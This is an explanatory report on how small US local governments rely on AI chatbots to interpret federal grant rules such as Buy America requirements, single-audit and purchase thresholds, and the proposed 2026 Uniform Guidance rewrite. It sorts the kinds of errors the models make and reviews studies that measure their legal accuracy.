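# Reliability risks when small local governments depend on AI to read regulations and grant rules

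## The rules a small government must read, and why it asks a chatbot

Local governments in the United States work under rules that other governments write. A town that repairs a water main with federal money, a school district that buys buses and a resident who files to run for the county board all have to find out what a statute, regulation or grant notice requires. So do special districts, which are local governments with a single purpose, such as water supply or fire protection. Many have no lawyer to ask, and increasingly they ask a general-purpose AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These systems are language models, programs that produce text in answer to a request. Their answers are often right, but a misreading, meaning any wrong account of what a rule requires, is written as fluently as a correct answer, and the person asking is often poorly equipped to tell them apart.

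Federal grants are a good example of the difficulty, because the rules for a single purchase can be spread across half a dozen documents that differ in date and legal force.

### One requirement, from statute to award

On November 15, 2021, President Biden signed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which contains the Build America, Buy America Act. That second act barred federal agencies, from May 14, 2022, from committing money to an infrastructure project unless all the iron, steel, manufactured products and construction materials in it are produced in the United States. The law binds the heads of federal agencies, and its requirements apply to a town only when the town accepts the money.

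Congress left the details to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2023) describes how it settled them. In April 2022, OMB sent agencies a memorandum, M-22-11, with a definition of "construction materials" that it called preliminary and non-binding. On February 9, 2023, it published a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily publication of proposed rules, final rules and notices. Proposals are not binding. OMB invited comments on this one and received about 1,950. The final version, published there on August 23, 2023, included changes such as adding engineered wood to the list of construction materials and folding a separate standard for composite building materials into the one for plastics. It took effect on October 23 as part 184 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the compiled body of federal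 rules in force, arranged by subject.

The rules that apply to a town's project depend on when the agency obligated the award (legally committed the money), so two neighboring towns laying the same kind of pipe in the summer of 2024 could have been subject to different rules. Awards obligated between May 14, 2022, and October 22, 2023, fall under the old memorandum. Later awards fall under part 184, but if a project already had an award from the earlier period and received another within a year of October 23, 2023, the memorandum generally governed the second award too.

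Under part 184, a plastic water pipe is a construction material, and every step of its manufacture must take place in the United States. Pumps are harder to classify because the rule depends on what they are made of. If iron and steel account for more than half the cost of a pump's components, every step from melting the metal to coating it must be domestic. Otherwise the pump is a manufactured product, which qualifies if it was made in a US factory and US components account for more than 55 percent of the component cost. An agency can waive the preference, for instance if it would raise the cost of the whole project by more than 25 percent, but the town has to ask in writing.

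A federal agency announces a grant competition in a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO). *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of some 40,000 such notices, says each must contain a program description, review criteria, restrictions and eligibility requirements. The notice governs the competition, while the terms and conditions of the award directly bind the town that wins. OMB requires agencies to include the Buy America preference in the terms of every infrastructure award, and the same language must go into each subaward, contract and purchase order under it. Bateyko and Levy note that agencies can rarely add new rules once funding begins, so the documents a town accepts at the start matter a great deal.

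The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the sources of a grant's rules, with the program's statute first, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and the award terms. A town clerk reads them in roughly the opposite order, starting with the notice and the award, and may never open the statute.

Most of the general rules on federal grants are in the Uniform Guidance, part 200 of title 2 of the CFR. It covers which costs a grant may pay for, how a recipient must buy things and when the recipient needs an audit. Although the text is in the CFR, OMB classes it as "guidance, not regulation". It has legal force because at least 35 departments and agencies have adopted it in their own regulations and because award terms apply it.

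On May 29, 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies published *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposal of more than a hundred pages that would give the text regulatory force in its own right. It would also abolish fixed amount awards, under which recipients do not report their actual costs, and widen agencies' power to terminate grants. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then barred OMB from finishing the rule before December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In mid-November, Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026) reported that Congress had not yet decided whether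 to extend the block.

As of December 5, 2026, the existing Uniform Guidance stands. A detailed proposed replacement, which has no legal force, is in the Federal Register and uses many of the same section numbers. In the alert *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, warns that some agencies are moving to write pieces of it into their own policies. A town could therefore find a proposed requirement in the terms of an award while the rule is still only a proposal.

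### Money that comes through a state

Much federal money reaches towns through a state. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, funds state programs that lend to local water systems. In such a grant, the state is the "pass-through entity" and the town is the "subrecipient". Federal terms apply to the town unless the award specifically makes an exception, and the Uniform Guidance lets the state add requirements that it needs to meet its own responsibilities. State law on bidding or public records also applies.

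The controlling text, the official wording that legally decides a question on a given date, may be a clause in a state agency's agreement. A town employee could read every relevant page of the CFR correctly and still miss the state's earlier reporting deadline.

### Who does the reading

In a small government, the person who reads all this usually has several other jobs. For *No Front Door* (2023), U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that lends volunteer technologists to governments, spoke to individuals and organizations representing more than 350 communities. It found that the applicant was often the sole administrator of a small local government, and that grant work typically fell to part-time staff or outside contractors. Funding notices were intimidating and slow to assess, and questions to the agency went unanswered. One technical adviser compared a federal application to throwing a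 tennis ball into an abyss. The director of a small town's transportation department could imagine spending a lifetime on grants the town had a legitimate claim to, but the department had gone through the process fewer than five times.

This research is qualitative and defines a "small" community as one with up to a million people, far more than most towns have. It is better evidence for why offices give up than for how many do.

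The size of the federal grant system is part of what makes it hard for small governments to use. Peters (2023), *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, told a hearing of the Senate homeland security committee that more than 50 federal agencies distributed grants to more than 131,000 recipient organizations through more than 1,900 programs, each with its own application and award process. The grants had totaled over $1 trillion the previous year. Peters, the Michigan senator who then chaired the committee, said smaller communities often cannot afford to employ grant writers or comply with complicated federal guidelines, and that irregular funding makes it hard to hire permanent staff. Detroit had enlarged its grants team in 2017 and still struggled. The city's deputy chief financial officer told the same hearing that she could only imagine how hard the process was for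 smaller cities, according to The Bond Buyer's *Senate panel looks at boosting federal grant access for small communities*.

Sabety and Asad write in *Simplifying federal grant seeking*, a U.S. Digital Response guide for small communities, that funding notices usually run 40 to 100 pages. In Route Fifty's *How AI is helping local governments access federal grant funding*, the chief executive of a company that sells grant-finding software described notices of hundreds of pages and waits of weeks or months for an agency's reply. That author has a product to sell, but the complaint is common. Yeung and Hector, writing for the National Association of Counties in *Streamlining Federal Grants Act*, say applicants often work through dozens of pages of technical language just to learn whether they are eligible. The bill they support would require plain language and a summary of no more than 500 words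 for each funding opportunity, but it was still awaiting action in a Senate committee when they wrote.

Grant money seems to go to places with more staff. The Route Fifty commentary cites one year of a federal disaster-prevention program in which seven low-capacity counties received $50 million and 70 high-capacity counties received $1.5 billion. That is about $7 million per low-capacity county and $21 million per high-capacity county, so the bigger gap was in how many counties won anything. KTVZ's *Rural communities still at a disadvantage when competing for government grants* reported an analysis by the nonprofit Headwaters Economics, which found that less than a fifth of a recent round of climate grants went to low-capacity communities. Noveck (2026), who runs a program that builds AI tools with governments, cites a Massachusetts estimate that the state's communities are eligible for about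 $17.5 billion in federal grants and obtain less than 30 percent of it.

These figures need some caution because they do not separate trouble with the rules from other reasons for losing, such as a lack of local matching funds. A government that is eligible for a competitive grant is also far from certain to win it. Still, the figures fit what people in these offices describe.

### How a language model answers

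A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, called the training data, which includes a good deal of law and the summaries, guides and forum posts that people write about law. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Further training shapes the program to answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting numbers capture patterns in the text, sometimes word for word and more often loosely, but they don't include a collection of statutes that the program can look up.

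When a clerk types in a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate a long stretch of working, which helps with hard questions. But nothing in this basic procedure checks the answer against the official wording. A model that has learned the general format of federal citations well but a particular provision poorly can produce a plausible section number that does not exist. This kind of error, in which a model presents invented content such as a nonexistent statute or court case as fact, is called a hallucination. A model can also misapply a real rule.

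A model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff. The data for a model with a cutoff in spring 2023 could have included the 2022 Buy America memorandum and the February 2023 proposal, but not part 184, which did not yet exist. A later cutoff helps, but the data still includes years of writing about the superseded rule alongside the new one. For a model trained after May 2026, it may also include OMB's proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance.

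All of this applies when a model answers from memory, using only what it learned in training. The alternative is retrieval, in which software finds documents through a web search or among the user's uploaded files and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model can then draw on the documents' actual wording, including wording newer than its training cutoff. Widely used chatbots can search the web, and current models can process a hundred-page notice at once.

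Retrieval is a large improvement and the better way to ask grant questions, but the answer depends on the documents the model receives. A search may turn up a consultant's old summary or a proposed rule. An uploaded funding notice will not contain the state's added conditions or the parts of the CFR that it only cites. The model also still has to interpret the text.

### The case for asking anyway

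Whether a small office should use such a tool depends heavily on what it would do otherwise. Most of these offices were never going to hire a grants lawyer, though the chatbot does look risky compared with a careful one. U.S. Digital Response found that too many small communities opt out of pursuing grants because the process is so complex. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is that no expert reads the notice and the town never seeks the money. Noveck also considers this a fairness problem, because Congress set these funds aside for local communities and complexity effectively locks the smaller ones out.

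Sabety and Asad suggest a modest use. A model can pull the eligibility rules, deadline, funding amount and matching requirement out of a long notice, while people review budgets and specific legal requirements. They offer sample prompts and no accuracy figures, but the logic is sound for a first look. If the model wrongly reports that a town is eligible, the staff lose some days on a doomed application, which hurts in a small office but has a limit. If it wrongly reports that the town is ineligible, the town misses a grant that it would probably have missed anyway had nobody read the notice. (An office that would have asked a neighboring town or its state association is in a different position, and there the error is a real loss.)

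A town that accepts a grant takes on obligations it would not have had if it had never applied. If it then buys the wrong pump on a chatbot's advice, it has broken terms it agreed to and may have to pay the government. The advice to leave legal requirements to human review is also hard to follow at this stage, because it assumes that someone in the office knows what those requirements are.

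## How a plausible answer can misstate a rule

An office that does not know what a rule requires cannot recognize a wrong answer by reading it. But it can know which mistakes to expect, because they follow from how grant rules are organized and how models work.

Grant rules exist in many near-identical versions. The Office of Management and Budget issued the Uniform Guidance in 2013 and revised it in 2020 and 2024, and states have their own audit and bidding laws in similar language. A model answering from memory has learned from writing about all of these rules, and its answers lean toward whatever appeared most often. Corbo (2026) recounts a small example in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*. In an experiment, a US judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", and it described the sled but left out the regional sense, a stocking cap.

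*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026), a study of how models recall state Medicaid rules, cites earlier research in which models recalled facts about less popular subjects less well. The reason is less clear, but one hypothesis is that prominent facts crowd out obscure ones. Feng tested for one form of this and found no significant effect, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

A model will therefore probably do better on a long-standing federal rule that thousands of people have written about than on a rule that changed last year, applies in one small state, or exists only as a county office's unwritten practice. Retrieval helps with recent changes if the search finds the current text.

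### Six kinds of misreading

Looking up an answer's citation works well against only one common kind of misreading, the invented provision. For example, a model might tell a town of 900 people that a section of the Uniform Guidance exempts places with fewer than 1,000 residents from competitive bidding, when no such exemption exists. If the section number is also invented, the clerk can find the error in a minute by looking it up. But if the model cites a real section on purchasing, the clerk has to read it to see that the exemption is missing.

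People get identifiers wrong too. In *OMB's May 29 Rewrite Of 2 CFR Part 200*, Almeida (2026) sends readers who want to comment on the proposed grant rule to docket OMB-2026-0001. Anyone who checks the Federal Register notice will see that it gives the docket as OMB-2026-0034.

An outdated answer was once correct for the place asked about but no longer is, such as an audit threshold of $750,000 for a fiscal year that began in 2026. The section behind the answer is real, so confirming that it exists would not reveal the error. Reading the current official text would, but a web search may lead elsewhere. One city's *Single Audit* page states the $750,000 rule in the present tense and reports the increase to $1 million only in the next paragraph. Search software often passes a model fragments of a page, and a fragment that ended after the first paragraph would be a clear, official-looking statement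 of the old rule.

A wrong-jurisdiction answer correctly states the rule of another state or locality. Connecticut, for instance, requires a state audit in addition to the federal one, and the State of Connecticut's *Federal and State Single Audit Updates* reports that a 2024 law raised the state threshold from $300,000 to $500,000. Suppose a town in another state asks about its own state's audit rule and is told $500,000. A search reveals the error immediately if the answer cites Connecticut's Public Act 24-132, but if the answer gives only the dollar figure, a search may well turn up the Connecticut page and seem to confirm it.

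An outdated answer can be hard to tell from one that applies to another jurisdiction. In one of Feng's examples, a model gave Oklahoma's Medicaid income limit for parents as 41 percent of the poverty level. That was Iowa's current limit, but it had also been Oklahoma's in 2018. The distinction matters little to someone who needs the right number today, but it matters to a developer because newer data would fix only the outdated answers.

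Models can also mistake a proposed rule for a final one. The 2026 proposal would require grant recipients to use E-Verify, the federal system for confirming that workers may legally work in the United States. According to Brownstein's *"Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance" Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the current and proposed texts, this requirement would go in a new paragraph (f) of section 200.303. The existing section, on internal controls, doesn't include it. A clerk who searches only for the section number will find a real section and won't notice that paragraph (f) is missing from the current CFR.

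A dropped exception or cross-reference is harder to notice because every word of the answer may be accurate. Under the current section 200.333, a state may pass federal money to a town as a fixed amount of up to $500,000, but only with the federal agency's prior written approval. An answer can cite the right section and give the right dollar limit but leave out the approval requirement, an error that could undo the whole arrangement. The clerk has to read to the end of the section and then turn to section 200.201, which sets further conditions.

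The last kind is a guess at an unpublished local procedure. Even a published procedure can be easy to miss. According to the State of Connecticut's *Office of Internal Audit* page, bodies that fall below the federal audit threshold must file an Audit Exemption Notification Form with that office. This is a state requirement, so a model working from the federal rule alone would omit it. Many other procedures are not online at all. A state grant officer may want invoices by the tenth of the month, or a county clerk may accept candidates' nomination papers only by appointment. A model can easily substitute whatever is usual elsewhere. Since there is no citation to look up, the only real check is to ask the office concerned.

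### The audit threshold

The single audit is a yearly audit of a government's finances and of its compliance with federal award rules. Under section 200.501(a) of the Uniform Guidance, whether a town needs one depends on how much federal money it spends in its fiscal year. On April 22, 2024, OMB published a revision in the Federal Register that raised the threshold from $750,000 to $1 million. *Single Audit Threshold Rises to $1 Million*, a guide from the accounting firm Pease Bell, says this was the first change in a decade. The old figure therefore had ten years to spread through handbooks, audit reports and city websites.

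When the new threshold applies depends on when a town's fiscal year starts. In *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*, the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, the federal office that collects these audits, lists the threshold as $750,000 for fiscal years starting before October 1, 2024, and $1 million for those starting on or after that date. A town that spends $850,000 of federal money a year is above the old threshold but below the new one.

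| Fiscal year | Threshold | Does spending $850,000 trigger an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2024, to June 30, 2025 | $750,000 | Yes |
| October 1, 2024, to September 30, 2025 | $1,000,000 | No |
| January 1 to December 31, 2025 | $1,000,000 | No |
| July 1, 2025, to June 30, 2026 | $1,000,000 | No |

In the summer of 2025, the clerk of a town with the July-to-June year might ask a chatbot about the year that just ended and be told that the threshold rose to $1 million on October 1, 2024. That is close to true, but the old threshold governs the town's whole year because it began on July 1, 2024, even though nine months of it came after the change. The town would then skip a required audit, which could put its federal money at risk.

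A year later the clerk asks again, and this time the chatbot relies on its training data and gives the outdated figure of $750,000. The town then pays for an audit that the federal rule no longer requires. This wastes money, which hurts in a small budget, but it doesn't break any rule.

Small errors in wording also change the result. The accountants Gorfido and Herold wrote in their *Single Audit Update* slides that the change applies to fiscal years "beginning after October 1, 2024", leaving out "on or" before "after". Many governments start their fiscal year on October 1, and a reader who took the slide literally would apply the old threshold to such a town for an extra year.

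AAFCPAs' *Upcoming Increase in Single Audit or Program-Specific Audit Thresholds* gets the date right but exempts organizations "receiving" less than $1 million, when the test is money spent. A town that received $600,000 this year but spent $1.1 million, including an advance from the year before, needs an audit. The summary was written by competent professionals for clients who can call them with questions. An AI model that retrieves the summary and repeats it accurately passes on the error without offering that chance to ask.

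The total also includes federal money that the town received through the state, and section 200.502 has separate rules for counting loans. A water system with a federally funded state loan could know the right threshold and still miscalculate its total.

Other parts of the 2024 revision depend on the date of the award. The Ohio Auditor of State (2024) explains that most of the changes apply to awards made on or after October 1, 2024, whatever the recipient's fiscal year, and that some grants will stay under the old version for years. One such change raised the flat rate that a recipient may charge for overhead from 10 to 15 percent of most direct costs. A town with one grant from August 2024 and another from 2025 may have to use 10 percent for the first and 15 percent for the second at the same time. A chatbot that answers "15 percent" without asking when the agency made the award would then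 be wrong about the first grant.

### The purchase thresholds

The Uniform Guidance also sorts purchases by size. Up to the micro-purchase threshold, a town can generally buy without competing quotes if the price is reasonable. Above that, up to the simplified acquisition threshold, it needs quotes from several suppliers, and for larger purchases it needs formal bids or proposals. The guidance takes both thresholds from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for the federal government's own buying, so they can change without any edit to the text the town is reading.

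The accounting firm Sikich puts the micro-purchase threshold at $10,000 and notes that a recipient may certify a higher limit for itself, up to $50,000. Its summary wrongly places OMB inside the Department of Labor and gives the whole 2024 revision the fiscal-year start date that applies only to the audit changes. In October 2025, the micro-purchase threshold reportedly rose to $15,000 and the higher purchase threshold from $250,000 to $350,000. Those two new figures are unconfirmed, and anyone relying on them would first need to check the current definitions in the acquisition regulation.

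If the report is right, a town needed quotes to buy a $12,000 mower in September 2025 but may not have needed them that November. A $300,000 roof would have moved from formal bidding to quotes. But the state's bidding law, the award, or the town's own purchasing policy may set lower limits. If the town has certified a higher micro-purchase limit, that limit is in its own files, and a general-purpose model cannot find it unless somebody uploads the policy.

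When a threshold rises, an outdated answer is usually safer than one that applies the new figure too early, because it leads a town to collect quotes or buy an audit it did not need. When a rule adds a new duty, the outdated answer is the more dangerous one. For example, a town that follows grant advice from before the Build America, Buy America Act would miss the domestic-content requirement altogether. As a rough guide, answers that remove work need more careful checking than answers that add it.

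### A proposal with the same section numbers

The proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance could easily mislead a language model. OMB deliberately kept the existing structure and section numbers, which helps experts compare the two texts, but a search for a section number brings up both. Section 200.333 currently allows fixed amount subawards with approval, while the proposed version would ban them.

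OMB planned to have a final rule in effect on October 1, 2026, and much of the commentary from that summer treats the date as fixed. The headline of Almeida (2026), *OMB Just Proposed the Largest Rewrite of Federal Grant Rules Since 2013*, also includes the words "Eight New Compliance Mandates Land October 1". A person reading it in June would have understood from the word "Proposed" that the rule was not final. Training data that ends that summer may include many such articles and nothing about what came next, so a model trained on it could easily tell a clerk in November that the mandates are law.

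The September stopgap law then blocked the proposal through December 11. Nonprofit Brief explains that the block also covers any substantially similar rule, and that a rule OMB had hurried to issue before the president signed the law would have had no force during that time. The proposal did not change the single-audit threshold, so the figures in the table are correct under either text.

No final rule existed as of December 7, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. The foundation, which wants the block extended, reported that OMB had not commented publicly on its review of the comments and that Congress was still negotiating the next funding bill. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule whenever it is ready. The rule would have to appear in the Federal Register and generally could not take effect until at least 30 days later, so January 2027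 is about the earliest realistic date.

Brownstein expects lawsuits if the final rule closely follows the proposal. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Sweeping Proposal* (2026) describes a letter in which 22 attorneys general and two governors call the proposal unconstitutional. A court could suspend the final rule after it appears in the CFR, and a clerk who looked up the official text would find wording that was not in force.

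Nonprofit Brief advises grant recipients to ask for the citation if an official tells them that the new rules already apply, "because there is not one". That is good advice unless an agency has already copied part of the proposal into the terms of the town's award. Such a clause may well bind the town, even though the chatbot was wrong to call the OMB rule final. At least one agency, the National Science Foundation, read the comments and removed the provisions in its draft policy that rested solely on the proposal, according to AIBS.

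### Judging an answer by its authority

Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit. But the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The chatbot cited a real rule on the right subject, but that rule does not govern this case.

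Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use this example to argue that the usual tests of legal AI check for the wrong thing. The answer would pass a test of whether its citation exists, and also a test of whether the citation is relevant. They propose testing whether the law justifies the claim, which they call legal warrant. A claim has legal warrant only if the cited authority exists, supports the claim, applies in the legal context at hand, is current on the date of the analysis and has the legal status that the answer gives it.

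They apply this test only to "consequential" claims, those that could plausibly change what the user does. They grade separately how the system handles a gap. A good answer might give the part the law supports and ask for a missing fact. A complete refusal earns little credit if a narrower answer was available, and stating an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law earns none.

When the chatbot told the town with a July-to-June fiscal year that it needed no audit, its citation to section 200.501(a) was real, current and relevant. The only error was applying the new threshold to a fiscal year that began on July 1, 2024, which the threshold did not cover. A better answer would have asked when the fiscal year started.

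It also shows that the framework needs some adapting for grants. The context Taranukhin and Shwartz would record includes the jurisdiction, the date of the analysis and the stage of the proceedings, but not the fiscal year or the award date. If a town asks in December 2026 about the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, the superseded figure is correct, but an evaluator who only compared the answer with the current CFR would mark it wrong.

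The accountants' summaries are perhaps the best argument for the warrant test. Suppose a model tells a town that it needs no audit because it received less than $1 million, and links to the AAFCPAs page. The answer would pass a test of whether the source supports the sentence, because the page contains that statement. It would fail the warrant test, because an accounting firm's blog post cannot change what section 200.501 requires. Many search results on grant rules are summaries like this one.

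The proposed rule fails the test on both legal status and timing. The existing Uniform Guidance is a harder case because it is formally guidance, a status that the law firm Akin Gump's analysis, *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*, traces to sections 1.100 and 1.105 of title 2. A very literal grader could cite those sections to mark down the statement "part 200 requires your town to do this", although it is true in practice. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect each legal system to need its own scheme for ranking sources. A scheme for grants would have to include guidance that becomes binding through adoption, and give the award agreement a prominent place.

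A town clerk might object that the town needs the right answer and that the quality of its legal support is a lawyer's concern. This objection is hardest to answer when a local procedure is unpublished. If a model correctly guesses that the county wants invoices by the tenth, the town is no worse off, but the answer still fails the warrant test because nothing supported it. That seems right for judging a tool, since the same guess could be wrong in the next county and the clerk couldn't tell the difference. The test is less obviously right as the only score, because an evaluator would also want to know how often the answers were correct. Taranukhin and Shwartz would keep a conventional answer key alongside their own labels.

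They concede that the method takes more work than grading answers right or wrong. They estimate that a test of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and difficult questions could take longer. They also argue that retrieval hasn't solved the problem, because someone still has to check that the retrieved text supports the conclusion and that no other provision overrides it.

The evidence so far is slight. For each of six questions in their pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers by hand: one that applied the default rule and cited a real source, one that broadly refused, and one that gave only what the law supported. The 18 answers yielded 42 pairs of claims and authorities. The pilot shows that a person can apply the labels, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail. The researchers expect their method to expose more hidden errors in how sources support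 claims, legal status, the stage of a case and how systems handle gaps than in place and time. For grant rules, place and time would probably rank higher, because the answer often depends on a state line or a start date. The researchers also acknowledge that the extra work is less urgent if warrant scores rarely change which systems look reliable on high-risk questions.

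## Tests of models on rules that vary by place and date

No published test appears to measure how well language models answer a town's questions about US grants. Researchers have tested the models on related subjects, including Medicaid limits, food assistance, unemployment insurance, eviction law and South Korea's rules for research funding. In most of these, as with grants, the right answer depends on the place or date.

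### Medicaid limits from memory

Feng ran the most direct test of whether models give answers from the wrong jurisdiction. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, has income limits that vary by state, so Feng could change only the state's name in a question and check each reply against an official table. The test covered the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each question defined the limit exactly and asked for the July 2025 figure as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered all 153 questions twice, with a fresh request each time.

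Feng then sorted the wrong answers by a fixed procedure. A number the state had used in an earlier year, going back to 2018, counted as outdated. A number could count as another state's limit only if it matched nothing in the state's own record and the model gave it both times.

| Limit | Model | Correct, of 102 answers | Outdated both times, of 51 places | Another state's both times, of 51 places |
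|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 6 | 4 |
| Pregnancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 2 | 12 |
| Infants | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48% | 4 | 3 |
| Infants | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 1 | 9 |
| Parents | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21% | 12 | 3 |
| Parents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 13 | 4 |

Both models did worst on the income limit for parents, mostly because their answers were out of date. Some states set this limit in dollars, so the equivalent percentage of the poverty level changes every year as that level is updated, even if nobody amends the rule. The purchase thresholds in the Uniform Guidance could cause similar errors.

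Claude gave another state's limit for 10 of the 153 questions, and GPT did so for 25. For example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405 percent for infants in New Mexico and Maryland's 259 percent for pregnant women in Louisiana. Another 8 of Claude's answers and 6 of GPT's were standard federal figures such as 138 percent. A model could make the same kind of error by giving a town the federal audit threshold when the town's state has its own.

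The count of wrong-jurisdiction answers depends heavily on how strictly the researcher checks. Counting every wrong number that matched some other state would have given totals of 37 and 47, while the strictest check gave 8 and 15. Even a strict match doesn't prove that the model confused two states, because the 51 places share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, and some wrong numbers will match another state's by chance.

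Feng also tested the models under hard conditions. They had no search, did little or no reasoning before answering, and had to reply with a bare number in a fixed format, so they could not express doubt. A clerk using an ordinary chatbot with search turned on would probably get better answers. The test is still informative about chatbots that answer without searching, and the clerk may not notice when that happens.

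### Asking the same question again

A simple precaution is to ask the model the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. This works when the model's probabilities are spread over several figures, because repeated answers will tend to differ. But if training has strongly associated one wrong figure with the question, that figure will be the most likely answer every time.

In Feng's test, getting the same answer twice from a model was weak evidence that the answer was right. Claude gave the same answer twice to 118 questions, and 51 of those answers were wrong. GPT did so for 142 questions and was wrong on 62. More than 40 percent of each model's repeated answers were wrong, even though Feng did not count an answer as an error if it was right under another common way of stating the limit.

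In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) found that error rates were lower when more of a model's repeated answers to the same question matched word for word. They took 100 problems from Reddit posts by people seeking legal advice and removed anything that revealed the location. They asked three models from late 2024 which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model answered every question ten times, and lawyers compared the most frequent answer with the law it cited.

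The two results are compatible. Ten repetitions of a whole paragraph give uncertainty more chances to show than two repetitions of a single number. Curran and colleagues report a strong correlation (about -0.89), but it is between levels of agreement and the average error rate at each level, so it doesn't establish that any particular stable answer is right. A clerk who gets two different answers has good reason to stop and check, but getting the same answer twice is only weak evidence that it is correct.

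### Real laws with the wrong contents

The lawyers in the three-city study found errors in 45 percent of the answers for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney, counting small slips such as a citation to the neighboring subsection. Serious errors made up 24, 37 and 46 percent, respectively. The study calls all of these errors hallucinations, a broader use of the word than this report's, but only 0.5 percent of answers cited a law that did not exist. The other faulty answers cited a real law but gave a subsection that did not exist or misdescribed what the law provided.

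The Sydney results also suggest that models are more accurate on national law than on state law. Errors appeared in 39 percent of the answers that cited Australia's national employment act and in all 32 that cited the state's tenancy act. Curran and colleagues suspect that training data contains less writing about smaller jurisdictions, but they did not test this. Differences between the legal systems could also matter. The Los Angeles answers cited 37 different laws and the London answers cited 78, because California gathers much of its law into a few large codes.

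Two older papers shaped much of this research. As Curran and colleagues recount, Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that public chatbots frequently misstated legal facts, and that their accuracy about court decisions varied among the federal circuits, the regional divisions of the US appeals courts. Magesh and colleagues (2024) then found false statements in answers from legal research tools that used retrieval, so supplying models with documents had not solved the problem.

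The models in those papers are now several generations old, and many chatbots can search the web. Models may also make up legal sources less often now, but the half-percent figure is poor evidence of that because it comes almost entirely from statutes and regulations, while much of the earlier concern was about court cases.

Models from 2026 have considerably more legal knowledge. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote short sets of facts and asked models multiple-choice questions about the outcome under the law of China, California and Germany. When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer at least 98 percent of the time. In a harder version, the models had to match each jurisdiction to an outcome from a pool. Claude got all three right in 87 percent of cases, GPT in 44 percent and Gemini in 41 percent.

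Both results have limitations. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three AI models had already agreed on its answer and its legal sources, which removed many of the questions that models find hard and so inflated the near-perfect scores. On the matching task, GPT placed each jurisdiction correctly about half the time and all three correctly 44 percent of the time, so it usually got everything right or nearly everything wrong. Either confusion between legal systems or trouble with the answer format could cause this pattern.

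The citations were much weaker than the answers. Even when the question named one jurisdiction, the three models scored between 46 and 61 on a scale where 100 means citing exactly the expected sources. A clerk who checked the citations for a correct answer might well find a wrong provision or a missing one. It seems sensible to ask about one named state at a time and to compare it with the neighboring state in a separate question.

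### Search and follow-up questions

The best test under ordinary conditions, in which a chatbot can search the web and the user can reply, covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-assistance program formerly called food stamps. States run the program, except in ten states where counties or regions do, so its rules have some of the same layers as those of a grant that passes through a state.

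*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, contains 459 scenarios with scoring guides that SNAP policy experts checked. The company bases its published scores on a random sample of 230 scenarios. Each scenario has about seven criteria for scoring the answer, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets across all the scenarios tested. A score of 70 percent therefore doesn't mean 70 percent of the answers were right. An answer could meet most of its criteria and still get the income limit wrong, or miss several and still be right on the main point.

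An AI model does the grading. On a sample of 124 criteria, it agreed with the human experts 80.6 percent of the time. It failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passed 7 that they had failed, so the published scores may be somewhat too low.

Vals AI tested the models in four conditions, combining web search or no web search with a conversation or no conversation. In the conversations, another AI model played the person seeking help. An earlier version of the results, which Vals AI dates June 9, 2026, gives quite different averages.

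| Condition | Current version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| One answer, with search | 32.7% | 49.5% |
| Conversation, no search | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Conversation, with search | 58.4% | 56.3% |

In the current version, conversation adds about 24 points and search adds fewer than 5. Vals AI says this is because a good answer depends on the person's circumstances, which caseworkers learn through a careful interview. Someone who asks whether a work bonus affects their benefits has left out the size of the bonus and whether it will recur, and no search can supply those facts. Grant questions often leave out necessary facts too, as when a clerk asks about the audit threshold without saying when the fiscal year starts.

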